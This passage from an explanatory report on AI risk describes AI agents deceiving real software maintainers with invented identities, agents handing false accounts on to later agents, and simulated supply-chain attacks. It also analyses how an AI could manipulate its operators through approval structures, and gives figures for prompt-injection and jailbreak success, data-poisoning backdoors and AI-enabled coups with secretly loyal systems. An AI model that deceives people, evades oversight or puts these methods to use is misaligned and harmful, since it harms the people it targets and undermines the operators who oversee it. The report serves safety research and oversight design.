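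The episode is evidence both for and against the agent's ability to deceive. The agent planned a deception with several invented characters and changed its story when someone objected, which goes well beyond anything in the persuasion experiments. It still failed, because the maintainer could look at the code instead of trusting any of those characters. A member of the public who grew suspicious also opened the code in an isolated environment as a precaution. But one refusal doesn't show that other maintainers would have refused too, and AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on people being alert.

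The deception didn't last long either. It began on July 25 at the earliest, and on July 28 AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic and stopped every run within an hour. In another run, however, an agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same task and instructions for using its accounts, and later agents found and used them. If agents can take over one another's false identities, a deception can continue after the agent that started it has stopped.

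### Whether the model knew the people were real

It would matter a great deal if Mythos 5 had thought the developers were fictional. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes reasoning in which the agent concluded that it was probably 2026 and that GitHub, which hosted the project, was "genuinely real". Yet it seems to have decided that the developers were part of the test. According to AISI's technical report, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people.

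In its first report, AISI called the evidence so far mixed and couldn't be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real. AISI's October follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, examines why Mythos 5 pursued the attack and draws wider lessons about model behaviour and oversight.

Whether Mythos 5 believed the developers were real matters more for judging its inclinations than its abilities. If it thought they were characters in a test, its behaviour is weaker evidence of how it would treat people it knew to be real. But the maintainer faced the same fake identities either way, and an agent that mistakes real people for fictional ones can harm them whatever its motives.

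OpenAI's models have shown this behaviour too. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Gooding's article for the security company Socket, *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, covered the results, and Plushcap's summary of it lists deceptive identities among the violations. That same month, OpenAI added a warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that finding no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

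The results of these simulations are good evidence that a more capable model may be more inclined to try deception. But the projects were not real, so the results provide almost no evidence of whether the model would fool a careful human.

### What influence campaigns have achieved

Influence campaigns also depend on sustained deception, and people now use AI to help run them. In August 2026, OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts that had promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank in Israel. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, reports that the pro-Russian operation used the names of real researchers. Paganini (2026), in *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*, points out that it needed no dramatic fake videos. The operators built something that looked respectable,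 filled it with enough material to seem genuine, and sent people to it through social media.

OpenAI had described other campaigns in its February report. Accounts tied to Rybar, a Russian network, used ChatGPT to draft and translate posts for several platforms, according to Digital Watch. Other accounts had links to Chinese law enforcement, and their users planned influence campaigns, reported dissidents en masse and drafted forged material. When the model refused to help, related efforts continued with other tools.

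These campaigns suggest that producing convincing text is only a small part of reaching people. The supposed think tank needed social media to attract readers, and Digital Watch reports OpenAI's view that a campaign's impact depended heavily on coordination and the reach of its accounts. An AI acting for itself would also need to obtain this kind of access.

A respectable-looking front could also be useful in a takeover, because people might work for it without knowing its real purpose. Deceiving helpers can be easier than persuading them, since they have little reason to check if the work looks ordinary and the organisation looks normal. However, people ran all of these campaigns, so we can't tell from them whether an AI could manage one alone. OpenAI also eventually banned accounts these people were using.

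### Whether an AI could manipulate its own operators

An AI's operators have several advantages over a survey participant. They know they are dealing with an AI, they can record everything it writes and does, and they can discuss it with colleagues.

Knowing that they are dealing with an AI probably protects people least. The investors in the DeepMind experiments thought they were trying out an AI investment platform, and the model still influenced what they did with their money. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't tell participants whether they were talking to an AI, but they cite earlier research in which messages labelled as AI-generated were no less persuasive, so people seem to judge an AI's arguments much as they judge anyone else's.

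Experience of the AI's mistakes offers more protection. In the quiz, participants quickly lost trust in Claude. But the quiz made Claude argue for the wrong answer about half the time, which is a poor strategy for a deceiver. An AI that wanted to mislead its operators could be honest and useful in 999 answers out of 1,000, which would give them good reason to trust it and few chances to learn otherwise before an important lie. The quiz result therefore probably overstates how well operators would protect themselves.

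Even a patient AI's important lies tend to leave evidence. The building firm's agent can explain a false payment persuasively, but the money will still be missing from the account. Operators can check the records without relying on the AI's explanation, much as the maintainer could look at the code. AISI also had full transcripts of its agents' actions, while the maintainer saw only what the agent disclosed.

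Records are useful only if somebody reads them. AISI's team learned of the July incident from general security monitoring, because it had no system for watching the tests as they ran. That same month, OpenAI's agents went unnoticed for days even though the company had their written reasoning. A company with thousands of agents can't read everything they produce, and will probably use another AI to summarise it. If that AI is a copy of the one under suspicion, or makes the same kinds of mistake, its summaries are a much weaker check than reading the records themselves.

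Comparing notes is a good way to catch an AI that tells different people different things. It also makes invented people less useful, since employees can usually find out whether a colleague exists. But it does little against a false story that the AI tells everyone. If an agent tells the whole security team that a faulty sensor caused an alarm, their accounts will all match, so someone has to inspect the sensor to find out whether the story is true.

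How an organisation grants permission may matter more than how persuasive the AI is. In the 2026 experiments, 48% of participants who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI. Suppose an AI had the same 48% chance of getting each employee to approve a dangerous request, and each employee decided independently. If three particular employees all had to approve, the AI would succeed about 11% of the time. If any one of ten employees could approve the request alone, and the AI could ask all ten, it would almost certainly succeed.

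These figures are only an illustration. Supporting a policy in a survey is much easier than approving something that could get you fired, and real colleagues influence one another. An AI that asked ten people for the same favour would also run a considerable risk that one of them would report it. But the comparison shows why it is a mistake to ask only whether AI is persuasive enough to manipulate its operators. All the persuasion experiments tested people who decided alone, like Yudkowsky's gatekeepers, and organisations can have more than one person make each decision.

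If AI persuades largely by producing more arguments than people can examine, operators could also require it to keep its requests short and give themselves time to think before answering. This would help, but the AI in the 2026 study was still as persuasive as coached elite debaters when it had to write briefly and slowly. Operators also often use the AI because they want long answers.

The evidence gives little support to the idea that a current AI could talk a wary security engineer into betraying the company and helping the AI for months. AISI describes only one serious attempt to manipulate a wary person, and it failed. The effects measured in experiments mostly fade. The evidence better supports a scenario in which an operator who has come to rely on an AI approves a reasonable-looking request without checking it. The operator wouldn't have to knowingly do anything wrong or change their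 mind about anything important. In Cotra's account of how a takeover might go, people mostly fail to notice what is happening.

The experiments hardly test that possibility, because they put strangers together for about ten minutes. A more useful experiment would give employees an AI assistant for several months. The assistant would work honestly nearly all the time, then attempt a single deception with harmless consequences. The employees would keep their usual records, colleagues and workload, and their employer could measure how many of them checked what the assistant had told them.

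## How AI systems can be hijacked through the people who operate them

AI agents can be deceived as well as deceive others. Someone who hijacks an agent can use its skills and permissions, so an AI that does not seek power could still help a person who does.

### What an operator controls

The building firm gives its payment agent standing instructions, often called a system prompt, which the model reads first. Someone who can edit this text can change how the agent behaves in every task. The firm also chooses what data the agent reads and what tools it has. A dishonest supplier can't edit the instructions, but can send invoices that mislead the agent. How much harm those invoices do depends largely on the agent's tools.

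The developer normally controls the training data and the model's files. Tampering with the training data could affect every customer of the finished model. The files contain the model's weights, which are the numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy of the weights has the same complete control as the user of an open-weight model.

Someone without this access may still get an agent's help by claiming to have it. Anthropic reports in its September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that the model accepts claims of authorisation it can't verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 does.

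### The changes to Grok

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, started making claims about violence against white people in South Africa. The Decoder (2025) reports that xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" made to the system prompt early on May 14. The company had given the same explanation for an incident in February.

xAI said that someone had got around its review process for changes to the prompt, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). It promised new checks on employees' ability to make such changes, and later published Grok's system prompts. But xAI didn't say who was responsible, and outsiders have only the company's word that nobody in charge had approved the change.

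If xAI's account is right, the person who changed the prompt needed no hacking skills, only knowledge of how to avoid a review. The change was easy to notice because the subject appeared in Grok's answers to unrelated questions. A slight slant in its answers about one election candidate might have lasted much longer. Publishing the prompt makes this kind of tampering easier to catch, as long as the published version is the one Grok is using.

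### Hijacking an agent through what it reads

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into material that an agent will read, such as an email or a web page, and the agent follows them as if they came from its operator. The attacker needs no access to the operator's systems. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools for these attacks. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes four research teams that broke AI agents within ten days in July 2026.

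The best public measurements come from competitions run by Gray Swan, an AI security company, in which people attack agents in simulated workplaces for prize money. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one held in spring 2025, in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. More than 60,000 of those attempts succeeded. Attacks through outside data succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks in direct conversation.

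In a later competition, attackers had the harder goal of making an agent do something harmful and then give its user no sign of it in the final answer. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

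These rates probably exaggerate the danger of a single message, because the attackers could see the agent's earlier conversation and knew which action they needed. But even against Opus 4.5, attacks succeeded at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios. Those attacks also worked 44 to 81% of the time on the other models, and one template worked in 21 scenarios with minor changes. An attacker can therefore spend a long time finding an attack that works and then use it on many organisations.

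Some newer models resist attacks much better. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, November 2025) reported that sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards about half the time if they had ten tries. On Gray Swan's benchmark of known attacks, attacks on Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded within ten tries 0.7% of the time and within 15 tries 1.0%. Among other companies' models, the lowest 15-try rate was 9.2%, and most were between 24% and 53%. The benchmark's attacks differ from those behind the 2025 estimate, so the improvement since then is hard to measure exactly.

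The same Anthropic document reports a much worse result for Fable 5.1 against an automated attacker, which Gray Swan had trained on 40 coding scenarios using earlier Claude models. Given 200 attempts at each scenario, the attacker succeeded at least once in 31 of them, or in 18 when Anthropic added its protections against injected instructions. Few real attackers can practise on their exact target, and 200 attempts might attract attention. Still, a company that relied on the 1.0% figure alone would badly underestimate what a determined attacker could do.

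Scores on known attacks also go out of date. The Decoder reported that attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded within 15 tries 2.0% of the time on Gray Swan's benchmark. By September, after 670 attacks and nine scenarios had been added to the test, the rate for the same model was 4.8%. The test had changed in other ways too, so the new attacks may not explain the whole increase. Opus 5 also resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios, but OpenAI has said that the problem may never be fully solved.

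How well an agent resists attacks can depend heavily on what it is doing. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 never worked in one coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, they worked 17.8% of the time on the first try and 78.6% of the time within 200 tries. If each try had an independent 17.8% chance, an attacker would almost certainly succeed within 30. Since the success rate was only 78.6% after 200, some situations seem much harder to exploit than others, so operators have a reason to find the vulnerable ones and keep agents out of them.

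More capable models aren't reliably harder to hijack. The automated attacker hijacked Claude Sonnet 5, which is less capable than Fable 5.1, in only 7 of the 40 coding scenarios. Dziemian and colleagues found a weak link between capability and resistance that could have been due to chance. In Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, outside researchers complain that Mythos 5 got worse at blocking injected instructions and that Anthropic reported this beneath a reassuring headline. Hacking skill has risen quickly from one generation to the next, but resistance to hijacking seems to depend more on how much work a developer puts into it.

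### Getting past a model's refusals

A user may also want a model to do something its developer has forbidden. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says the institute found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested. The effort required differed 40-fold between two models released six months apart.

*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that in AISI's work, the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months. Safeguards against biological misuse took about 5 hours to defeat, while those against some other harmful requests took 10 minutes. Open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

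Seven hours of expert work will stop most merely curious people, but it won't deter a spy agency. Attackers can often use something simpler, such as the false story told to Claude in the 2025 espionage campaign. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 as a coding agent without its extra safeguards, the model refused 90.3% of plainly malicious requests and went along with about one in ten.

### Tampering with training data and using the model's files

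Someone who tampers with training data can try to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model encounters a particular trigger. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would be impractical for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model).

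About 250 malicious documents were enough for the attack to work at every model size, although the largest models had over 20 times more clean training data than the smallest. For the largest models, the documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The attack failed with 100 documents. The models behaved normally until the trigger appeared, so an ordinary test would probably have missed the problem.

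However, the hidden behaviour was only to produce gibberish. In a separate experiment, the researchers taught a model to switch from English to German, and further training on clean data slowly weakened the effect. They also used a later stage of training to make models comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, which is closer to what an attacker might want. But obeying a trigger is much simpler than secretly serving someone's interests for years, and the largest models in the study were far smaller than today's leading ones.

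Someone who controls a model's files and training doesn't need such tricks. Anthropic tested a version of Mythos 5.1 that had received less training to avoid harm. In a simulated social network, the model was told to run campaigns lasting several weeks, despite account bans and other obstacles. One campaign was meant to discourage people from voting for a candidate, and the other to inflame social divisions. The model's median scores were 29.5 out of 32 on the first and 28.5 on the second. The fully trained version refused to take part.

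Other copies of Claude played the targets, so the scores are weak evidence of whether the campaigns would have worked on real people. They do show that the refusals came from training that the developer could choose to leave out. Developers already set different limits for different customers. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products are the same underlying model, with stronger cybersecurity and biology safeguards on the one that anybody can use.

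### How a person could use AI to seize power

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) considers how a head of state, a military official or the head of an AI company could use much more advanced AI systems to seize power. Such a coup would leave a human in charge, at least at first, so it isn't an AI takeover in the strict sense, but the result could be just as permanent for everyone else.

Even dictators depend on other people. Soldiers can refuse to fire and civil servants can refuse to carry out orders, which gives them some power over anyone who wants to rule alone. A leader who replaced them with AI systems loyal only to the leader would no longer need their consent. AI workers could also keep the economy and the government running during a general strike.

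An AI system's loyalty could also be secret. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a chief executive replaces employees with obedient AI systems and tells them to make the next generation secretly loyal to the executive. Each generation passes this loyalty on, until an army buys systems that will obey the executive in a coup. Anthropic argued in its August 2026 risk report that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment was low for its models. Outsiders can't easily check a claim like that, since the people best placed to plant a secret loyalty may also control what auditors can see.

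A small group might keep the most capable AI for itself and use it for weapons design, hacking, propaganda or political strategy. Forethought notes that past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening. A group that could hack into some of a country's military robots and disrupt the rest might not need to win over many soldiers.

Making AI obey its operators wouldn't remove this danger, and could make it worse if the wrong person operated it. Forethought adds that a usurper might unknowingly rely on AI systems that were only pretending to be loyal. If the coup succeeded, those systems could then take power from the usurper.

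### Whether an unreliable AI would be any use

Unreliable AI agents would be of little use to someone trying to seize power. An AI that invents results, misreads an order or alerts an opponent could ruin a coup, and plotters rarely get a second chance. Forethought says that all of the risk factors it identifies require AI far more advanced than the systems of 2025. The evidence on hijacking strengthens this argument, because an opponent might be able to turn the plotters' own AI systems against them.

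The reply is strongest where AI has to replace people entirely. A leader who replaces the army with machines has nobody to turn to when the machines fail. The reply also answers the concern about secret loyalties fairly well, since an AI system would have to hide its loyalty through years of testing and then recognise the right moment to act.

The unreliability of current models is a much weaker safeguard when skilled people use AI to do more of what they already do. The spies in the 2025 campaign could check Claude's claims and discard the false ones, and they still got into several organisations. A secret police force could use agents to read millions of private messages and have officers review the people the agents flagged. Mistakes would be terrible for the innocent people arrested but might do the regime very little harm.

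But relying on skilled people brings back some of the old protection against coups, because each of them could expose the plot or refuse to help. Suppose each helper has an independent 1% chance of giving the plot away. A plot with 100 helpers would stay secret about 37% of the time, while one with ten would stay secret about 90% of the time. So if AI let ten people do the work of a hundred, it could make a coup much easier even if it weren't reliable enough to run one.

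Current AI may not allow such a large reduction. Language models can take over a lot of office work, analysis and hacking, but they can't occupy a parliament building, so the plotters would still need soldiers or police. It would also be hard for one group to gain an overwhelming advantage by keeping the best AI to itself, because several companies have similar models, and open-weight models, which are the easiest to misuse, follow within months.

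Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent suppliers and make sure no one person can direct enough of it to stage a coup. It also wants AI companies to share their most capable systems with several independent groups, and to protect those systems even from senior executives. These measures, like xAI's promised checks on changes to Grok's prompt, work only if the people in charge can't get around them.

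## How reliability falls as tasks get longer

A person using AI agents to seize power, or an AI trying to seize it for itself, would need the agents to complete long tasks without making ruinous mistakes. Like people, agents fail more often as tasks get longer. Researchers can measure how quickly the success rate falls with task length, at least for tasks with a clear right answer. Most of the evidence comes from METR.

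### How METR measures a time horizon

Like AISI in its hacking tests, METR expresses an AI's ability as a time horizon. This is usually the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the AI completes successfully 50% or 80% of the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% version because it was unclear what benchmark scores meant for real work.

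METR first times people on its tasks, which come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives two examples. Speeding up a tool that tests stock trades takes a programmer about eight hours, and fixing the steering of a four-wheeled robot whose wheels slip takes about 30 hours. The people METR hires have about five years of relevant experience on average. METR uses the geometric mean of the successful times, so if two people finish a task in two hours and eight hours, it counts as a four-hour task. Where METR has no reliable timings, it mostly relies on experts' estimates.

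Each AI agent then attempts every task six times, with limits on time and tokens. METR's reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking, and every attempt counts as either a success or a failure. METR then fits a curve that relates an agent's success to the length of the task:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β is how steeply its success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the success rate is one half. Rearranging the formula gives the horizon at any success rate p:

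horizon at success rate p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At an 80% success rate, the first bracket equals one quarter. An agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours would have an 80% horizon of 2.5 hours if β were 1, but only about 38 minutes if β were 0.5. Two agents with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ a lot in reliability.

The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can work on its own. Agents are typically several times faster than humans at the tasks they complete. METR's human testers also start with no knowledge of the project, much like new employees, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may not be able to do what a building firm's bookkeeper who has known the suppliers for years can do in two hours. The parts of a long task must also depend on one another. METR wouldn't count 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could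 each do one.

### Where the trend stands

According to Lee's account of METR's figures, GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, could do tasks that take a programmer about 30 seconds. GPT-4 reached four minutes in March 2023, OpenAI's o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026.

The estimated speed of this growth depends on the starting year. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026 with a larger set of tasks, puts the doubling time at about seven months since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. These figures suggest that growth is speeding up, though they also depend on the choice of tasks. METR's earlier set gave a doubling time of 165 days since 2023, rather than 131, and GPT-5's estimated horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes when METR changed the tasks.

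By spring METR was running out of hard tasks. Only 31 of its 228 tasks took eight hours or more, and it had timed people on just five of those. Its estimate for Opus 4.6 was 14.5 hours, with a confidence interval from about 5 hours to 66. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed the estimate to 8 or 20 hours. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, so the result is best read as "16 hours or more". METR also failed to get a reliable figure for GPT-5.6 Sol.

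Longer tasks are an obvious solution, but they are expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Lee also doubts that many experienced programmers would leave their jobs for weeks to do it.

On November 20, METR published results from an updated set of tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the set includes much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human times in the new set are estimates,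 so the work-week figure depends partly on judgments about how long people would take.

Even so, progress has been faster than some careful forecasts predicted. In January, Cotra's median guess for the longest 50% horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, and she gave only a 20% chance of more than about 40. By March, after Opus 4.6 came out, she had written in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative. Lee calculated in April that a doubling time of six or seven months would make 40-hour tasks feasible some time in 2027. But METR has added tasks since these forecasts, so some of the apparent gain could come from the change in the test.

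The doubling time is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for the uncertainty in METR's human timings and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a consistent timing error as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The analysis did not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger programmers. If METR did, those tasks look shorter than they should, and the doubling time could be wrong.

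Doubling the time horizon also doesn't always mean the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth may have been easier to achieve than it looked. This applies little to the growth since o1, which happened above 30 minutes, where difficulty rises much more steadily with task length.

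### What a constant rate of failure would predict

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler model. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in human working time. Its success rate then falls the way a radioactive substance decays:

success rate = 2^(−t/h)

The agent succeeds half the time on a task as long as its 50% horizon, a quarter of the time on one twice as long, and an eighth of the time on one three times as long. If its 50% horizon were 16 hours, its 80% horizon would be about 5.2 hours and its 99% horizon about 14 minutes.

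This model needs only one number, and it plausibly attributes the difficulty of long tasks to the extra chances they give an agent to fail. We can test it by comparing its predictions with measured 80% horizons. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's original figures for GPT-5, and those for Opus 4.6 follow from an analysis METR published in March 2026.

| Model | Measured 50% horizon | 80% horizon if the failure rate were constant | Measured 80% horizon |
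|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 3 hours 52 minutes | about 1 hour 10 minutes |

Both models failed more often on shorter tasks than a constant failure rate would predict. For Opus 4.6, the predicted task length is more than three times the actual one.

Some of this gap comes from the curve METR fits to the results. Leading models occasionally fail at very easy tasks, and the curve can only fit those failures by becoming flatter, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. METR recalculated both horizons as if Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this change improved the model's results, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours. With a 50% horizon of 9 hours, a constant failure rate would predict an 80% horizon of 2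 hours 54 minutes, so the gap is much smaller.

Errors in the human timings distort the curve in the same directions. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. Its correction for this gave Opus 4.6 a time horizon of roughly 7 hours 38 minutes at 50% reliability and 1 hour 16 minutes at 80%. A constant failure rate would predict nearly two and a half hours at 80%, so the correction removes only part of the gap. Such corrections are very uncertain. ErnestScribbler found that counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28 to 47%, while METR's correction lowers the 50% figure by about a third.

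METR also tried a more flexible curve that lets the failure rate rise or fall during a task. This curve predicted unseen results about as well as the standard one. With the timing correction, the fitted values for Opus 4.6 imply that the chance of failing in a given minute falls by about a fifth whenever the elapsed working time doubles.

The failure rate could fall as a task goes on because agents become more careful, or because some tasks suit an agent better than others. In a group of patients, the frailest tend to die first, so the death rate among the rest falls even if nobody gets healthier. Similarly, the long tasks that an agent completes will mostly be ones that suited it from the start.

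METR's repeated attempts favour this explanation. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its 50% horizon was in the middle of that time range. So an agent's chance of success varies between tasks near its 50% horizon, and an operator can learn from experience which ones to trust it with. Trying again would help only on the tasks with mixed results.

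Fithian's result is another problem for the constant-rate model. An agent with a one-hour horizon and a constant failure rate would succeed 98% of the time on a two-minute task and 71% of the time on a 30-minute one. But in METR's data, tasks of the two lengths are about equally hard for AI. The model is still a useful rule of thumb, but it treats length as the main cause of failure, although the kind of task seems to matter at least as much.

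### Why METR doesn't report a 99% horizon

For many purposes, success 80% of the time isn't nearly good enough. The building firm would not let an agent make payments unsupervised if it got one in five wrong. But METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because it would need many more tasks to measure one accurately. Those tasks would also have to be very short, which makes it harder to design them and to time people on them. The result would also depend heavily on the choice of curve and on any broken tasks.

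To be reasonably confident that an agent succeeds more than 99% of the time, METR would need about 300 tasks of similar length and no failures, because an agent with a 99% success rate would still pass 300 different tasks in a row about 5% of the time. METR's whole January set has fewer than 300 tasks. And if mistakes in the instructions made 2% of the tasks impossible, no agent could reach 99%.

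Extrapolating from the existing results doesn't give a reliable 99% horizon, because the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve. A constant failure rate would give Opus 4.6 a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes, while METR's standard curve, extended to 99%, gives about 19 seconds. These estimates differ by a factor of more than 30, even though both curves pass through the same 50% point.

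METR's analysis mentions research suggesting that people, too, fail at trivial tasks 0.5% to 1% of the time, so a person's 99% horizon might be very short. Banks and hospitals still do many long jobs well because people notice mistakes and check each other's work.

The trends for the 50% and 80% horizons are very similar, and METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow in much the same way. That is a reasonable guess, but METR hasn't measured it.

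### Compounding mistakes and recovering from them

Small error rates compound over a long plan. Suppose a plan has 32 steps, like AISI's simulated attack on a company, and every step has to go right. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time, independently of the others, would finish the plan 19% of the time. At 99% per step, it would finish 72% of the time.

If the 95% agent can retry each failed step once, a step fails for good only when both attempts fail, which happens one time in 400. The agent then finishes the whole plan 92% of the time, more often than the agent that gets 99% of its steps right without retries. It needs fewer than two retries on average. Restarting the whole plan after each failure would be far less efficient, since even five complete attempts would give the agent only a 66% chance of finishing at least once.

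Recovery matters as much as accuracy because a plan fails only when a mistake goes unfixed. The chance of an unfixed mistake at each step is the error rate multiplied by the share of mistakes that are not fixed. An agent that makes mistakes in 5% of steps and fixes four out of five of them does as well as one that makes mistakes in 1% of steps and fixes none. Either agent could double the length of plan it can manage by halving its error rate or the share of mistakes it leaves unfixed.

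Retries got the agents into Hugging Face even though most of their actions failed, but a retry helps only if the agent notices that something has gone wrong. If the 95% agent in the example noticed only half of its mistakes, its chance of finishing would drop from 92% to 43%. The building firm's agent would probably notice if the bank rejected an account number, but if it paid the wrong supplier and the bank accepted the payment, it might carry on for weeks without noticing. An agent also can't try again if its first mistake sends the money away or alerts a guard.

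Mistakes aren't really independent either. In 2025, Sinha and colleagues gave models the plan and knowledge needed for a long task, so the models only had to carry out the steps. The models became more likely to make a mistake once the text they were reading contained their own earlier mistakes. Larger models had this problem too, though it was much smaller in models that reasoned before answering. When one mistake makes the next more likely, recovering early helps even more than the simple calculation suggests.

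The calculation also shows how a small gain in reliability per step can look like sudden progress on a long task. Mythos Preview finished AISI's 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer version finished it in 6 of 10. If all the steps were equally hard and the agent couldn't retry, its success rate per step would have needed to rise only from about 96.3% to 98.4%, a difference that might barely have shown up on a benchmark of single steps. In fact, the model could retry until it ran out of tokens, so its accuracy on first attempts may have been much lower, and better recovery from failed steps could explain some of the gain.

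Agents have the most trouble recovering when they get no sign that they have failed. In one task in METR's November update, models design new AI tests for METR's researchers to use. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An agent can't test a research idea the way it tests a program, so it may finish such a task without noticing that it went wrong at the first step.

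### What happens when agents repeat the same task

A time horizon doesn't show whether an agent fails at the same tasks every time or at different ones. Researchers have to run each task repeatedly to find out.

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, whose team includes Kapoor and Narayanan, does this for 15 agents on two benchmarks. One simulates customer service, and the other, GAIA, has open-ended questions that often require searching the web. The team scores each agent on twelve measures of how consistently it behaves across runs, how well it predicts its own errors, how well it handles disruptions, and whether it breaks safety rules.

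Accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of new models, but overall reliability improved only a little. Newer models followed the same pattern. They were noticeably more accurate than their predecessors, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models know more ways to attempt a task and don't always choose the same one.

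The tracker's least encouraging result is that an agent's confidence can be a poor guide to whether it solved a task. The most accurate agent got 80% of its answers right, but when a task it had solved was paired with one it had failed, it was more confident about the solved one only 54% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The agent with the best overall reliability score reached 75%. An agent that can't tell its good answers from its bad ones can't pick out which to check again. It may still catch mistakes when a program crashes or a password fails, so the tracker's results are weaker evidence about that kind of work.

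The agents coped well with technical faults, such as a tool that stopped working, but some did noticeably worse when the researchers changed only the wording of the instructions. This weakness is awkward because an operator has no reason to think that a polite rephrasing could change the result.

The team has had to correct two problems that affected its earlier published scores. Its first formula for consistency gave a score of zero to every task on which an agent's results varied at all. Agents also looked up GAIA's answers online, and the team has since blocked access to common sites that host them. Similar problems may affect benchmarks that nobody has audited as carefully.

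These tests measure how consistent an agent is, but not how its consistency changes as tasks get longer. They also leave out the strongest models of late 2026.

### Whether reliability is lagging or arriving late

The Princeton team concludes that more capable models won't become dependable on their own and that developers need to work on reliability directly. METR's results suggest that, on tasks with checkable answers, reliability lags behind ability but is improving about as fast. Forecasts of AI progress depend on which view is closer to the truth. If reliability is only delayed, today's failures offer temporary protection. If it is falling further behind, agents could become highly capable while remaining unreliable.

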